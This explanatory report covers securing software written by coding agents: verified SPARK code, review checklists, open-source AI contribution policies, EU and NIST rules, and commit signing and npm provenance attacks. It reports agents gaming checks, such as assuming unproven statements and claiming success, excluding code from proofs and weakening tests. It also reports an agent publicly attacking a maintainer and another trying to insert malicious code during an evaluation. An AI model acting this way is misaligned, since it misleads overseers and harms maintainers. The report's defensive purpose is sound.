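Philipp had coding agents write security software, including encryption and secure network connections, along with proofs that the code was correct. The agents used SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for code that a prover can check. The prover confirmed all 49,280 statements it had to establish. For one encryption scheme, the human supervisor spent about six hours, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable implementation. Philipp estimates that the agents reduced the human time needed by a factor of 20 to 40, but that estimate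 rests on this single comparison.

The proofs for some components, such as the common encryption method AES, show that the code computes the right result. Those for the network protocols show only that the program has no run-time errors, such as reading outside its memory.

This difference explains a fault in the agents' implementation of SSH, the secure remote login protocol. Both computers in an SSH connection calculate encryption keys by combining several values in a fixed order, but the agent swapped two of them. The proofs were valid and all passed, because nobody had specified the order as something to prove. The opening exchange also succeeded, because it didn't depend on the order, but the first encrypted message failed when Philipp tried the program with OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation.

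A reviewer comparing the code with the SSH standard might not have noticed the swapped values. The test against OpenSSH was more reliable, and it worked because OpenSSH didn't contain the same mistake. Another fault, in an encryption scheme, passed both the proofs and the standard test values for the smallest key size. Only the tests for larger key sizes exposed it.

Agents can also cheat on proofs. When one couldn't prove some statements, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. A person noticed, and Philipp forbade this in the agent's instructions. The agent then excluded parts of the code from checking. Philipp couldn't ban exclusions completely, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to stay outside the proof.

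In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026), people review only the specifications, not the generated code or proofs. A hook prevents the agents from editing a specification after its review, and separate agents rerun all the checks. The system also treats the provers as untrusted, which is justified because the work found faults in three proof checkers and five of the solvers that such tools rely on. When Philipp attacked the system with deliberate faults, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforce the process, such as the one protecting the specifications, let some through in six places. Philipp fixed these, but the tools still run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could deliberately disable them.

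Proofs suit encryption and file formats because published standards define exactly what the code must do. An online shop has no such standard, so its owners would have to specify who may see an invoice, how to round tax and what happens when a payment arrives twice. Someone would then have to review that specification as carefully as code. The proof also would not show whether a new package was necessary or its publisher trustworthy. For most projects, proofs can replace human review of a few critical components, but people still need to review dependencies, workflows and permissions.

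### A checklist for the riskiest changes

The reviewer should read these changes in full, even if they are only a few lines long, and approve only the final version, after the last commit.

For a dependency change:

- Ask whether a package already in the project, or a few lines of code, would do the job.
- Compare the manifest with the lockfile. Every new lockfile entry should follow from a change in the manifest, and a new hash for an unchanged version is a reason to stop.
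- Count the new indirect packages and look for newly approved install scripts.
- Confirm that the version follows the team's rules on age and known vulnerabilities.

For a workflow change:

- Read the change before letting any workflow run on it, including the scripts and tests that the workflow starts. GitHub makes Copilot's cloud agent wait for a person's approval by default, but administrators can turn this off, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). Keep the approval step wherever workflows can reach secrets.
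- Check who can start the workflow, which secrets it receives and what its token may change.
- Make sure that every action has a full commit hash and that release workflows don't read a cache that other workflows can write to.
- Look for tests that the change deletes, skips or makes optional. An agent that can't pass a check may weaken it instead.

For a permission change:

- Write down in one sentence who gains access to what. If that isn't possible from the code alone, ask for more information, such as the plan for an infrastructure change.
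- Search for deleted lines as well as new ones, because removing a single check can open a page to everyone.
- Have a second person read any edit to the files that name required reviewers or instruct an AI reviewer.
- Compare the repository's protection settings with a saved copy every month. Administrators can change these settings without a pull request, so reviewers won't see the change.

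## Deciding whose contributions to accept and who answers for them

Even careful reviewers miss some faults, so maintainers of open-source projects also consider who sent a change. A company knows its employees and can hold them to a contract, but a public project gets changes from strangers and has to rely mostly on their record. Someone who has sent good fixes for a year usually gets a quicker review than a newcomer, and may eventually get permission to merge changes alone.

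### What a good record is worth

The xz backdoor is the best-known case of an attacker earning maintainer access. In 2021, an account named Jia Tan began sending patches to XZ Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, was short of time, and several other accounts, probably part of the same operation, pressed him to accept help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a hidden backdoor into servers that use SSH. The engineer Andres Freund discovered it a few weeks later, after noticing that logins took half a second too long. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the account.

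Jia Tan had to do more than two years of mostly useful work first, and few attackers would go to that much trouble. That is why a good record was reasonable evidence of good intentions. How strong the evidence is depends on a ratio:

odds that an account is hostile = odds before seeing the record × P(record | hostile) / P(record | honest).

Suppose one new account in 1,000 is hostile. If 5% of honest newcomers ever get twenty changes merged, but only 0.5% of hostile ones bother, an account with that record has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hostile. Now suppose agents do the work, and 10% of honest newcomers reach twenty merged changes but 20% of hostile ones do, because they need the record more. The chance rises to about 1 in 500, so an account with a good record is twice as likely to be hostile as a new one. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But if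 agents make a record easy for everybody to build, it no longer helps maintainers tell honest accounts from hostile ones, even if every change in it is good.

In February 2026, an account called Kai Gritun showed how quickly a contributor can build a record of merged work across many projects. According to the security company Socket, an AI agent used the account to open 103 pull requests in 95 repositories within two weeks. Maintainers merged some of them. At least 87 of the 95 projects received only one request, so their maintainers could not have noticed the pace without looking at the account's other activity. Nobody found malicious code, and the case isn't evidence of an attack.

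An operator can open fifty accounts today and use agents to keep them all active for two years, so an account's age and activity are weak evidence of who is behind it. Evidence from outside the platform is harder to produce in bulk, such as an employer who confirms the contributor's identity or a maintainer who has met them. But relying on it can exclude good contributors, many of whom use pseudonyms or live far from any conference.

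### An agent whose owner is missing

In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun opened a pull request with a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) reports that the account apparently ran on OpenClaw. Scott Shambaugh, one of Matplotlib's maintainers, closed the pull request. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice and told him to judge the code, not the coder. It later posted an apology but kept contributing to other projects and blogging about its contributions.

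Some readers doubted that the agent had acted on its own, since an owner can easily tell a bot to write such a post. Willison found both explanations plausible. Either way, Shambaugh didn't know who was responsible and had to ask the owner publicly to get in touch.

A correct fix works whoever wrote it, which is a reason to judge only the code. But after a merge, the project may need the author to explain the change or repair what it broke. The task in this case was also labeled "good first issue", which projects use for easy problems so that newcomers can learn by solving them. An agent that solves one saves the project a little work but leaves newcomers with one fewer problem to practice on.

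In July 2026, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The project's maintainer refused the code. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards. It found no resulting harm and disclosed the incident in its *Incident Report* that August.

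### Five projects, five sets of rules

Most projects that have written a policy on AI allow it under conditions, but some well-known ones have banned it.

| Project | AI-written changes | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Gentoo (2024 decision) | Banned | None, since the ban covers everything |
| QEMU (2025 rule) | Banned | None, since the ban covers everything |
| QEMU (May 2026 proposal) | Tests, documentation, mechanical changes and small fixes | A line in the commit message |
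| LLVM | Allowed if a person has reviewed everything first | A label for substantial AI content |
| Linux kernel | Allowed if a person reviews the change and signs off on it | Expected, but without a special tag |
| curl (2025 guide) | Allowed if they meet the normal standards | Required for problems found with AI |

#### Bans, and QEMU's second thoughts

In April 2024, the Linux distribution Gentoo banned contributions made with the help of language models. Its council cited concerns about copyright, quality and ethics, but allowed for an exception if someone could show that a tool raised none of them. The ban covers Gentoo's own code and documentation, but not the outside software it packages.

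The QEMU project, which develops a program that emulates whole computers, told maintainers in a 2025 rule to decline contributions they knew or suspected contained AI output. Its reasons were mainly legal. Models learn from code under many different licences, and the project saw no clear way for contributors to confirm that they had the right to submit what a model produced.

Bonzini (2026), in *[PATCH v2] docs/devel*, proposed relaxing this ban in May. He argued that a ban had been easy to maintain while model output was rarely usable, but that better tools had made it harder to justify. He added that projects that accept AI-assisted code had not run into serious legal trouble. His proposal allows AI for tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines, which are easy to remove if a copyright problem turns up later. Anything larger needs a maintainer's agreement in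 advance. Contributors would add a line stating whether they used AI for code, tests, documentation or research, but wouldn't have to name the model.

Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, saw a contradiction in this. A maintainer who accepts a large AI-written change can agree to the extra review work, but cannot accept a copyright risk on behalf of the whole project. He was also least comfortable with AI-written documentation. Code at least has to compile and pass tests, but only a human reader can catch an error in documentation. And if a model derives the documentation from the code, the project loses its independent record of what the code was meant to do. Michael Tsirkin replied that AI is very helpful to people who don't write English as a first language.

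The 20-line limit keeps reviews short and makes changes easier to remove. But it gives little protection against a hostile or careless change, because a single line can widen a permission.

#### LLVM's human in the loop

The LLVM project, which develops tools for building compilers, lets contributors use any tool as long as they read and review all the output before asking anyone else to. The contributor counts as the author, is fully accountable, and must be able to answer questions during review. The project also discourages passing a reviewer's comments straight to a model. Contributors must label substantial AI content to help reviewers, not to track which parts of LLVM a model wrote.

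LLVM bans agents that open pull requests or post comments without a person's approval, and it reserves issues labelled "good first issue" for people. It has made one exception, for a bot that maintains a particular set of build files.

LLVM's commit *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* cites a rise in nuisance contributions during 2025. Before language models, maintainers often reviewed whatever a newcomer sent, because it showed interest and the newcomer might stay. LLVM now expects a contribution to be worth more to the project than the time it takes to review. If reviewing a change takes half an hour and only one in ten is useful, reviewers spend five hours for each useful change.

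LLVM also has a procedure for contributions that break its rules, and it doesn't require the maintainer to prove that a model wrote the code. The maintainer posts a standard reply asking why the change deserves a review. If the contributor doesn't make the change smaller or more useful, moderators can lock the conversation.

#### The kernel's disclosure tag

Early in 2026, the Linux kernel project began asking contributors to mark AI-assisted patches with an "Assisted-by" line. At first the line gave the tool and the model version, as a July patch by Jeff Layton shows. By September, the kernel documentation called for only the word "LLM" and the names of any specialised analysis tools.

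Many contributors left the tag out, some because they hadn't heard of the rule and others on purpose. One participant in a July thread on the kernel's mailing list counted 706 tagged commits in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. For Linux 7.3, about 10% of 18,533 commits carried the tag, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Developers believe actual AI use is much higher.

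Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, defended the tag in July because he wanted to know when to review a patch as model output. Another developer replied that maintainers can't prove that a contributor who omits the tag is lying, so the rule penalises only those who are honest. Contributors who expect a slower or more hostile review if they disclose AI use have a good reason not to. By October, Kroah-Hartman also supported removing the tag.

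The Linux kernel documentation's current guide, *AI Coding Assistants*, no longer mentions it. Maintainers still want to know how a patch came about and have suggested that contributors explain this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. A separate guide in the documentation, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, covers older tools as well as chatbots and applies when a tool wrote a meaningful amount of the contribution.

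LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that if the code gets worse, nobody will be able to tell whether models caused it. That would be a real loss if the AI-use tag had been reliable, but so many contributors left it out that an untagged commit was never good evidence of human work.

The kernel also has instructions for AI assistants that look for bugs. An assistant has to try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, write and test a fix, and state plainly what it couldn't test. It must never send anything itself, so a person has to review the result and submit it.

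#### curl's experience with reports

curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, shows that the same technology can flood a project and help it. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, ended its rewards for security reports in January 2026 after a wave of worthless, often AI-written submissions. By his account, fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 described a real vulnerability, so the team had to read more than twenty to find one. Yet in autumn 2025, Stenberg had also merged dozens of fixes for problems that the researcher Joshua Rogers found with AI tools. Rogers checked his findings before sending them.

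curl's guide requires people to disclose when AI found a problem and to verify the finding themselves. It accepts AI-assisted code under the normal rules for style, tests and documentation, and makes the contributor responsible for licensing.

### Whether a ban is worth having

A ban lets a maintainer close an obvious case in seconds without discussing its merits, which matters to a project with one or two volunteers. It may also be the right choice for a project that considers the copyright risk unacceptable.

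But a ban is hard to enforce. It mostly stops people who would have disclosed their use of AI, since a hostile contributor can simply not mention it. A rule based on suspicion, such as QEMU's, can also exclude people who write stiff English or unusually tidy code without AI.

Turning away AI contributions also means losing fixes. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that in a recent kernel version, the BPF subsystem received more AI-written fixes than bug reports. Torvalds rejects rules against particular tools and wants developers to understand what they submit, but that doesn't settle how to deal with people who don't. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that one reviewer stepped down because poor AI patches took too much time. Both reports can be true, since good fixes for one subsystem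 don't give another subsystem's reviewers more time.

Projects can instead limit unknown accounts, whatever tools the contributors use. Maintainers can use GitHub's cap on open pull requests or accept pull requests only from approved collaborators. In February 2026, Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released Vouch, a tool that blocks newcomers from contributing until a trusted person vouches for them. Such limits would have slowed the Kai Gritun account, but they would not have stopped Jia Tan, whom the maintainer trusted, and they make it harder for honest newcomers to start.

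For most projects, LLVM's rule is a better default than a ban because it requires contributors to answer questions about their changes, and a maintainer can observe whether they do so sensibly. Good answers don't prove understanding, since a contributor can pass the questions to a model, but the maintainer can at least hold that person responsible for the answers.

### What a sign-off certifies

The Linux kernel, QEMU and many other projects require contributors to accept the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement that kernel developers introduced in 2004 after a company claimed to own some of the kernel's code. Contributors accept it by adding a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to each commit, but the line is plain text that anyone can type.

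By signing off, contributors certify one of three things:

- (a) They wrote the contribution, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's licence.
- (b) It builds on earlier work that, to the best of their knowledge, has a suitable open-source licence, and they have the right to submit it with their changes.
- (c) Somebody who certified one of these things gave it to them, and they haven't changed it.

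They also accept that the contribution and the record of it are public. They don't promise that the code is secure, that it works or that they have read it.

The certificate doesn't mention AI, so projects have had to decide how it applies. The kernel project holds that only humans can legally certify it, so an agent must not add a sign-off. It also makes the person who signs responsible for reviewing all the AI-written code and for the contribution as a whole, duties that go beyond the certificate's text. QEMU's doubts about model output concerned clauses (b) and (c), and Bonzini's proposal does not resolve them.

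LPAR argues that removing the kernel's tag could make its licence unenforceable in the United States, because AI output has no copyright there and nobody could tell which parts people had written. The US Copyright Office guidance it quotes covers what applicants must disclose when they claim copyright. That guidance lets people claim their own contributions, and the kernel contains decades of code from before language models. LPAR concedes that the law is unsettled. Its argument supports keeping good records of authorship, but it doesn't show that the licence has failed.

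### What European law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers hardware and software that companies sell or otherwise supply commercially in the EU. It normally wouldn't cover an online shop's own website, but it would cover an invoicing app that the shop's developers sold to other businesses. The duties fall mainly on the manufacturer, the company that markets the product under its name.

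Manufacturers must exercise due diligence when they build third-party components into a product, so that those components don't compromise its security. This duty also covers free open-source packages from projects with no commercial activity. The Act's introductory text gives examples, such as checking that a component gets regular security updates, looking it up in vulnerability databases and running extra security tests. Manufacturers who find a vulnerability in a component must report it to the component's maintainer and share any fix they develop. They also need a machine-readable list of at least the product's direct dependencies.

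The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. When manufacturers learn that somebody is exploiting a vulnerability in their product, they have 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Severe incidents include those that could lead to malicious code in the product. A hostile pull request that got into a released product could therefore be reportable, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

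People who contribute code to an open-source project that they aren't responsible for have no duties under the Act. It sets lighter rules for open-source stewards, which are organisations, such as foundations, that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. From December 2027, stewards need a documented security policy and have to cooperate with the authorities. They also have to report exploited vulnerabilities, to the extent that they take part in development, and severe incidents that affect the systems they provide for development. Stewards can't be fined under the Act. A volunteer who maintains a package alone and earns nothing from it isn't a manufacturer, and isn't a steward either, because a steward has to be an organisation.

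The Act has no special rules for code that an agent writes, so a requirement to label such code, or to have a person read every line, could only be inferred. The Act leaves the choice of checks largely to the manufacturer, though merging code that nobody has checked would make it harder to show that a product was developed securely. The due-diligence duty fits the packages that an agent chooses better than the code it writes, because packages are third-party components. The company answers for its own agent's code as part of its product, as it would for an employee's work.

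### What NIST recommends

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the Secure Software Development Framework, a list of recommended practices. Version 1.1 dates from 2022. The framework is voluntary unless a customer writes it into a contract. Its practices fall into four groups: preparing the organisation, protecting the software from tampering, producing well-secured software, and responding to vulnerabilities.

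Several practices in the NIST framework apply directly to agents, although NIST wrote them before coding agents were common. Organisations should define who is responsible for what and give people, tools and services only the access to code that they need, which already covers an agent's credentials. They should also check outside components, record where they came from, and review or analyse code for vulnerabilities. The framework lists approval by a code owner as one example of how to protect code, so a company can follow the framework without requiring human review.

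In a 2024 supplement for developers of AI models, NIST says it doesn't distinguish between human-written and AI-generated code because all code should be evaluated before use. This is the closest NIST comes to a rule on agents' code, but it doesn't specify who should evaluate the code or whether another model may do so.

### When an agent's pull request arrives

Suppose a volunteer maintains the PDF package that the shop uses. An account with no history in the project proposes a 60-line fix for a crash with certain fonts, and the fix's description reads as if a model wrote it. The maintainer could proceed as follows.

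1. Don't run the code, and don't let a workflow or another agent with access to secrets process it.

2. Check it against the project's published rules. If it breaks a limit on open requests, takes a good first issue reserved for people or comes from an agent acting alone where the project bans that, close it with a standard reply. The maintainer doesn't owe the account a debate. The rules should be in the repository already, since a rule invented for one case looks like a grudge.

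3. Ask for a responsible person. Someone has to state that they have read the whole change and will answer questions about it. A pseudonym is acceptable if the person stays reachable. If nobody responds within two weeks, close the request. Some useful fixes will be lost this way, including a few from people who were on holiday.

4. Have that person sign off if the project uses the DCO. If the agent added the line itself, send the request back.

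5. Ask for evidence that doesn't depend on the author. For the font crash, this means a small file that crashes the old version and works with the new one, tested in a container without credentials. The person should also explain why the crash happens and what they haven't tested.

6. Decide whether the change is worth the review time. If the crash is real but the fix is longer than necessary, ask for a smaller one or write one independently, and credit the report. A maintainer with no time may simply decline.

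7. Review the change according to what it could damage, and give no discount for merged work in other projects. If it also adds a dependency or edits a workflow, ask for those parts separately. An unfamiliar account has little reason to touch a release workflow, so a maintainer can refuse such edits outright and make any necessary ones personally.

8. Treat pressure as a reason to slow down. If the account threatens to complain publicly, or other unfamiliar accounts turn up to demand a merge, bring in a second maintainer and leave the request open for as long as it takes. Report harassment or apparent malice to the platform.

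9. After the merge, give the account no new permissions. If the change causes trouble and the responsible person doesn't reply, revert it. Permission to merge should depend on a separate decision by at least two maintainers, who have some evidence from outside the platform of whom they are trusting. A project with only one maintainer can ask somebody from a related project to be the second.

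## Signing commits and recording where code came from

Anyone can type another person's name into a commit's author field, so a project that trusts a contributor still has to check that a commit came from that person. A commit signature, which is much harder to fake, proves cryptographically that the holder of a particular key signed the commit. Many teams began requiring signatures at a time when the person who held the key also wrote the code.

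### What a signature covers

Suppose Maria, one of the shop's developers, commits the invoice feature. Git, the version control program, computes a hash of every file and combines these into one hash for the whole project. It then writes a short text that contains this hash, the hash of the previous commit, the author, the committer (whoever saved the change), the dates and the message. A signing program hashes that text and signs the result with Maria's private key. In simplified form, with C for the text and H for the hash function:

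signature = Sign(private key, H(C))

Verify(public key, H(C), signature) = valid or invalid

Changing a single character in any file, or in any earlier commit, changes C and makes the signature invalid.

A valid signature shows that somebody or something with access to the private key signed this exact text. Linking the key to Maria requires separate evidence. GitHub uses her account, where she uploaded the public key, as that evidence, and shows a "Verified" badge if the committer's email address belongs to the same account. The badge applies to the committer, so Maria can sign a commit that names somebody else as its author.

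The signature doesn't show that a person read the change, that the code is safe or that Maria meant to sign it. It doesn't reliably show when she signed it either, because users can set a commit's dates freely. A signature on the Miasma worm's backdated commit would have covered the false date along with the rest of the commit.

### When an agent uses the developer's key

Maria has set Git to sign every commit. She unlocks her key in the morning, and a background program keeps it unlocked so that she doesn't have to keep typing the passphrase. Later she asks an agent to write the invoice feature and leaves for a meeting. The agent writes the code and runs `git commit`. Because the key is still unlocked, Git signs the commit. After the agent uploads it, GitHub shows a Verified badge beside Maria's name, even though she hasn't seen any of the code.

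The signature would be just as valid if an attacker had used planted text to trick the agent into committing something else, or if a package's install script had obtained a signature from the background program. The attacker only needs to run code while the key is unlocked and doesn't have to copy it. A colleague who later investigates the commit can't tell from the signature whether Maria wrote it, approved it or never saw it.

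The easiest fix is to run the agent in a container that holds no signing key and have Maria commit the result herself from outside it. Her signature then shows that she, or another program on her machine, made the commit, but she may have committed the change without reading it.

### Separating the agent from the person

If the agent has its own account and key, Maria can reserve her signature for her own work. The team can limit that account to proposing changes, and can revoke its key without locking Maria out. If twelve developers share one agent account, the commit also has to record who assigned the task. The agent shouldn't be able to read its own key, because malicious instructions planted in text it reads could then make it sign anything. A service outside the sandbox can hold the key and sign only commits for the task's repository and branch.

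Sigstore, a free public signing service, replaces long-lived keys with keys tied to a login. The signing tool creates a new key, the developer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links the key to that login for ten minutes. A public log records the signature, so others can check that the certificate was valid when the developer signed. Someone who copies Maria's disk a week later finds no usable key. But gitsign, Sigstore's tool for commits, can keep a key in memory for those ten minutes to avoid repeated logins, and an agent running then could use it. The log also makes the developer's email address permanently public. GitHub has long shown these signatures as unverified.

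A physical security key can require a touch for every signature. Software can't fake the touch, so the signature shows that a person was present, but most keys have no screen to show what that person is signing. If an agent makes thirty commits a day, a developer who has to approve each one will soon touch the key whenever it blinks, without checking the commit. It makes more sense to let the agent sign its own commits and require a person's touch only for the tag that marks a release, after people have reviewed everything in it.

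A link from the commit to the log of the agent's session helps explain the change, though it doesn't prove identity. If a reviewer wonders why the agent added a package, the log may show that Maria asked for it or that a stranger recommended it in an issue. The log needs protection because it can contain credentials, as Cursor's did. It also has to last as long as anyone might need to investigate the commit.

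For most teams, a separate identity for the agent is the best place to start. Short-lived keys mainly prevent theft, which isn't the problem when an agent uses a key its owner has unlocked.

### How agents sign and label their commits

According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), the agent has signed every commit since April 2026 and previously couldn't work in repositories that required signatures. Each commit lists Copilot as the author and the person who gave it the task as co-author. The commit message also links to the session log, as GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) describes.

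Agents that run on a developer's machine, such as Claude Code, normally commit through the developer's Git settings, which determine whether the commit is signed and with whose key. The 2025 versions of Claude Code also added a co-author line naming Claude. Users could turn this line off.

A co-author line is as easy to fake as the author field. In June 2025, the blog safnet (2025) demonstrated this by copying Copilot's author details from a real commit onto a human-written one. The fake had no Verified badge, but neither did Copilot's real commits at the time, so the missing badge did not expose it. Copilot now signs its commits, so an unsigned commit under its name is suspicious.

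How far to trust a co-author line therefore depends on who signed the commit. When Copilot's cloud agent signs a commit, GitHub's system supplies the co-author's name and the log link, and the signature protects both from later changes. In a commit from Maria's laptop, the line is only what somebody with access to her key put in the message.

Vazquez-Elsayed warns in *Signed Agent Commits Prove Authorship, Not Correctness* that teams already confuse "signed" with "safe". Some teams may also have unknowingly relied on their signature rule to keep Copilot out. Since April, only their review rules can stop its code from reaching the main branch.

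### What a provenance attestation records

Even if every commit has a genuine signature, the package that users download may contain something else, because the build happens afterwards. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source and which build process produced a package. npm creates one automatically when a public repository publishes a public package through trusted publishing, a method that needs no stored token. It works in four steps:

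1. The maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow file may publish the package. Naming a GitHub environment, a set of extra conditions for a job, is optional (GitHub (2025)).
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues it a signed identity token that names the repository, the workflow and the branch.
3. npm compares the token with the maintainer's settings and, if they match, lets the workflow publish.
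4. The workflow uses its identity to get a short-lived Sigstore certificate and signs a statement that contains the package's hash and its source.

Someone who steals an old publishing token, as in the Cline case, can't produce such a statement from a laptop. Users benefit only if they or their tools check that the statement matches the repository they expect.

SLSA grades builds separately from source code. Its build levels differ mainly in how hard it is to falsify the provenance.

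| Build level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The build produces provenance, which may be unsigned |
| 2 | A hosted platform runs the build and signs the provenance |
| 3 | The platform also keeps builds from influencing one another or reaching the signing key |

npm's built-in provenance meets level 2, according to SLSA (2026). That is enough to expose an impostor package in a dependency confusion attack, because the attacker can't produce provenance from the real repository. It doesn't protect against hostile code that runs inside the real build. Developers on GitHub can reach level 3 by calling a shared build workflow instead of writing their own, but they then have to trust whoever controls the shared one.

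### Malicious packages with valid provenance

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript tools, in about six minutes. All 84 versions had valid attestations. SLSA's analysis gives the same account of how this happened as OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), which is a copy of the maintainers' advisory.

One of TanStack's workflows ran code from strangers' pull requests with the main repository's privileges. The attackers used this workflow to tamper with a cache of packages, which the release workflow later loaded. Their code then read the release workflow's identity token from the machine's memory and published directly to npm. Cline's triage and release workflows had shared a cache in the same way.

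The malware used stolen credentials to spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath. The campaign became known as Mini Shai-Hulud, after an earlier npm worm.

The attestations accurately listed TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch, so a user who checked them against the expected values would have found nothing wrong. The attackers had changed what ran inside the build, which the attestations don't cover.

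Some reports said the packages had level 3 attestations, and the SLSA project corrected them. It argues that a true level 3 platform would have blocked this attack by isolating the cache. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but the maintainers' account that the attack depended on the shared cache supports its argument. Level 3 wouldn't have prevented the original mistake of running strangers' code with high privileges.

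Signed commits wouldn't have stopped the attack either. According to the advisory, the attackers worked from their own copy of the repository and never changed the release workflow, so they didn't need to forge a signature on any commit to the main branch.

Both workflow runs that published the malware failed because the tests had found a problem, yet new versions still appeared on npm. SLSA estimates that an alert for releases from failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes. Another defence is for an independent party to rebuild the package from the same source on its own machines. If the build is reproducible, meaning that it produces an identical file every time, a tampered package won't match the clean rebuild.

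GitHub has since restricted less trusted workflows from changing the shared cache. It also announced that from 2 December 2026 it would, by default and with some exceptions, block public repositories from using the trigger that TanStack had misused (GitHub).

#### A comment that started a release

The attack on @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen, a package that generates code for calling web services, was simpler. Anyone could start its release workflow by commenting a certain phrase on a pull request. The workflow then fetched the code from that pull request, installed its dependencies and published the result. *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Compromised Through an Exposed npm Publishing Workflow* (Sharma, 2026) reports that an outsider used this to release ten malicious versions on 28 August 2026. The attacker needed no password or stored token, and the provenance pointed to the project's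 real release workflow.

The maintainer confirmed the cause publicly, according to the security company Corgea (2026). The maintainer then removed the comment trigger and revoked the project's publishing credentials, and npm deleted the ten versions.

Other evidence could have raised suspicion. Sharma found no reviewed source release that matched the new versions. One of them was also 5.7 megabytes, up from 42 kilobytes in the previous version. An automatic check for either problem would have been more useful here than checking the signature.

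Provenance didn't reveal who was responsible. The malware belongs to the Mini Shai-Hulud family, but about a day before the attack, police in Australia had arrested the people behind an earlier wave. Benamou (2026) writes in *Shai-Hulud Trinitite Hits @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen* that either leftover access or an imitator could explain this. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* that in September the security company CloudSEK linked another campaign to a compromised npm package with valid provenance.

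#### Limiting which runs may publish

An attacker who can push to any branch may be able to publish a release without exploiting a flaw in the release workflow. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* describes attackers who created a temporary branch and added their own workflow with the same filename as the real one. By default, npm checks the repository and the workflow filename but not the branch, so it accepted the releases.

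Maintainers can close this gap with the optional environment setting, because GitHub can restrict an environment to certain branches. GitHub can also make a job wait for a person's approval. This would probably have stopped the @7nohe release, since nobody on the project was expecting one. Approval is weaker against an attack like TanStack's, where a maintainer could approve a genuine release without knowing that the cache was poisoned.

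### The npm Trusted Publishing flaw

The TanStack and @7nohe attestations at least pointed to the right repositories. In October 2026, the security company Bloom Security disclosed a flaw that could make even this link unreliable. npm identified a trusted repository by its owner and name, such as shop/invoices. If the maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, somebody else could sometimes claim the old name, add a workflow with the right filename and publish the package.

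GitHub gives each repository a permanent number and includes it in the identity token. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), npm did not check this number until the repository had published its first version. The flaw therefore affected only settings that nobody had yet used.

Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. It tested the whole attack on its own package and repositories, and the release received a valid attestation that named the attacker's repository (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*). Because that repository used the old name, a user who compared only names would not have noticed anything wrong.

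Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. A new trusted publishing setting expires after 48 hours unless the project publishes with it, and the first release ties the setting to the repository's permanent identity. npm also rejects identity tokens from workflows triggered by a comment, which blocks the method used against @7nohe. Bloom doesn't know whether anyone exploited the flaw, and GitHub's statement to Zorz doesn't make clear whether the fix also ties older settings to permanent identities. Maintainers who have renamed a repository should check their settings and make sure they still control the old name.

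GitHub had already corrected a similar weakness in how workflows log in to cloud services. For repositories created after 18 June 2026, the identity that cloud services check includes the permanent numbers (GitHub, 2026). Any system that trusts a repository by name alone has the same weakness.

### Whether to require signatures

Signatures are most useful after something has gone wrong. If Maria's laptop is stolen, the team can revoke her key and list every commit it signed since the theft. The team should go by when the server received each commit, because a thief can backdate commits. It shouldn't rely on GitHub's Verified badge, which can stay on an old commit after the owner revokes the key. If each agent has its own key, the team can also find everything a misconfigured agent committed, including commits a developer forgot to label.

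Signatures also make impersonation harder, but someone who takes over an account may not need the owner's key. An intruder with full access can upload a new signing key. GitHub signs commits that users make on its website or through one of its APIs, so someone with only a stolen access token can sometimes create a Verified commit. A team that needs stronger assurance can keep its own list of accepted keys outside the repository and check commits against it.

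A valid signature can also make an attack look legitimate. Jia Tan signed the backdoored XZ releases with a genuine key, and the signatures correctly showed that the releases came from the project's co-maintainer.

Signing is extra work for volunteers, who have to create a key, protect it and replace it if they lose it. Someone who wants to fix one typo may give up. According to InfoQ (2026), npm has declined for a decade to have authors sign their own packages because it feared deterring contributors. InfoQ also notes that trusted publishing remains optional and that projects have adopted it unevenly.

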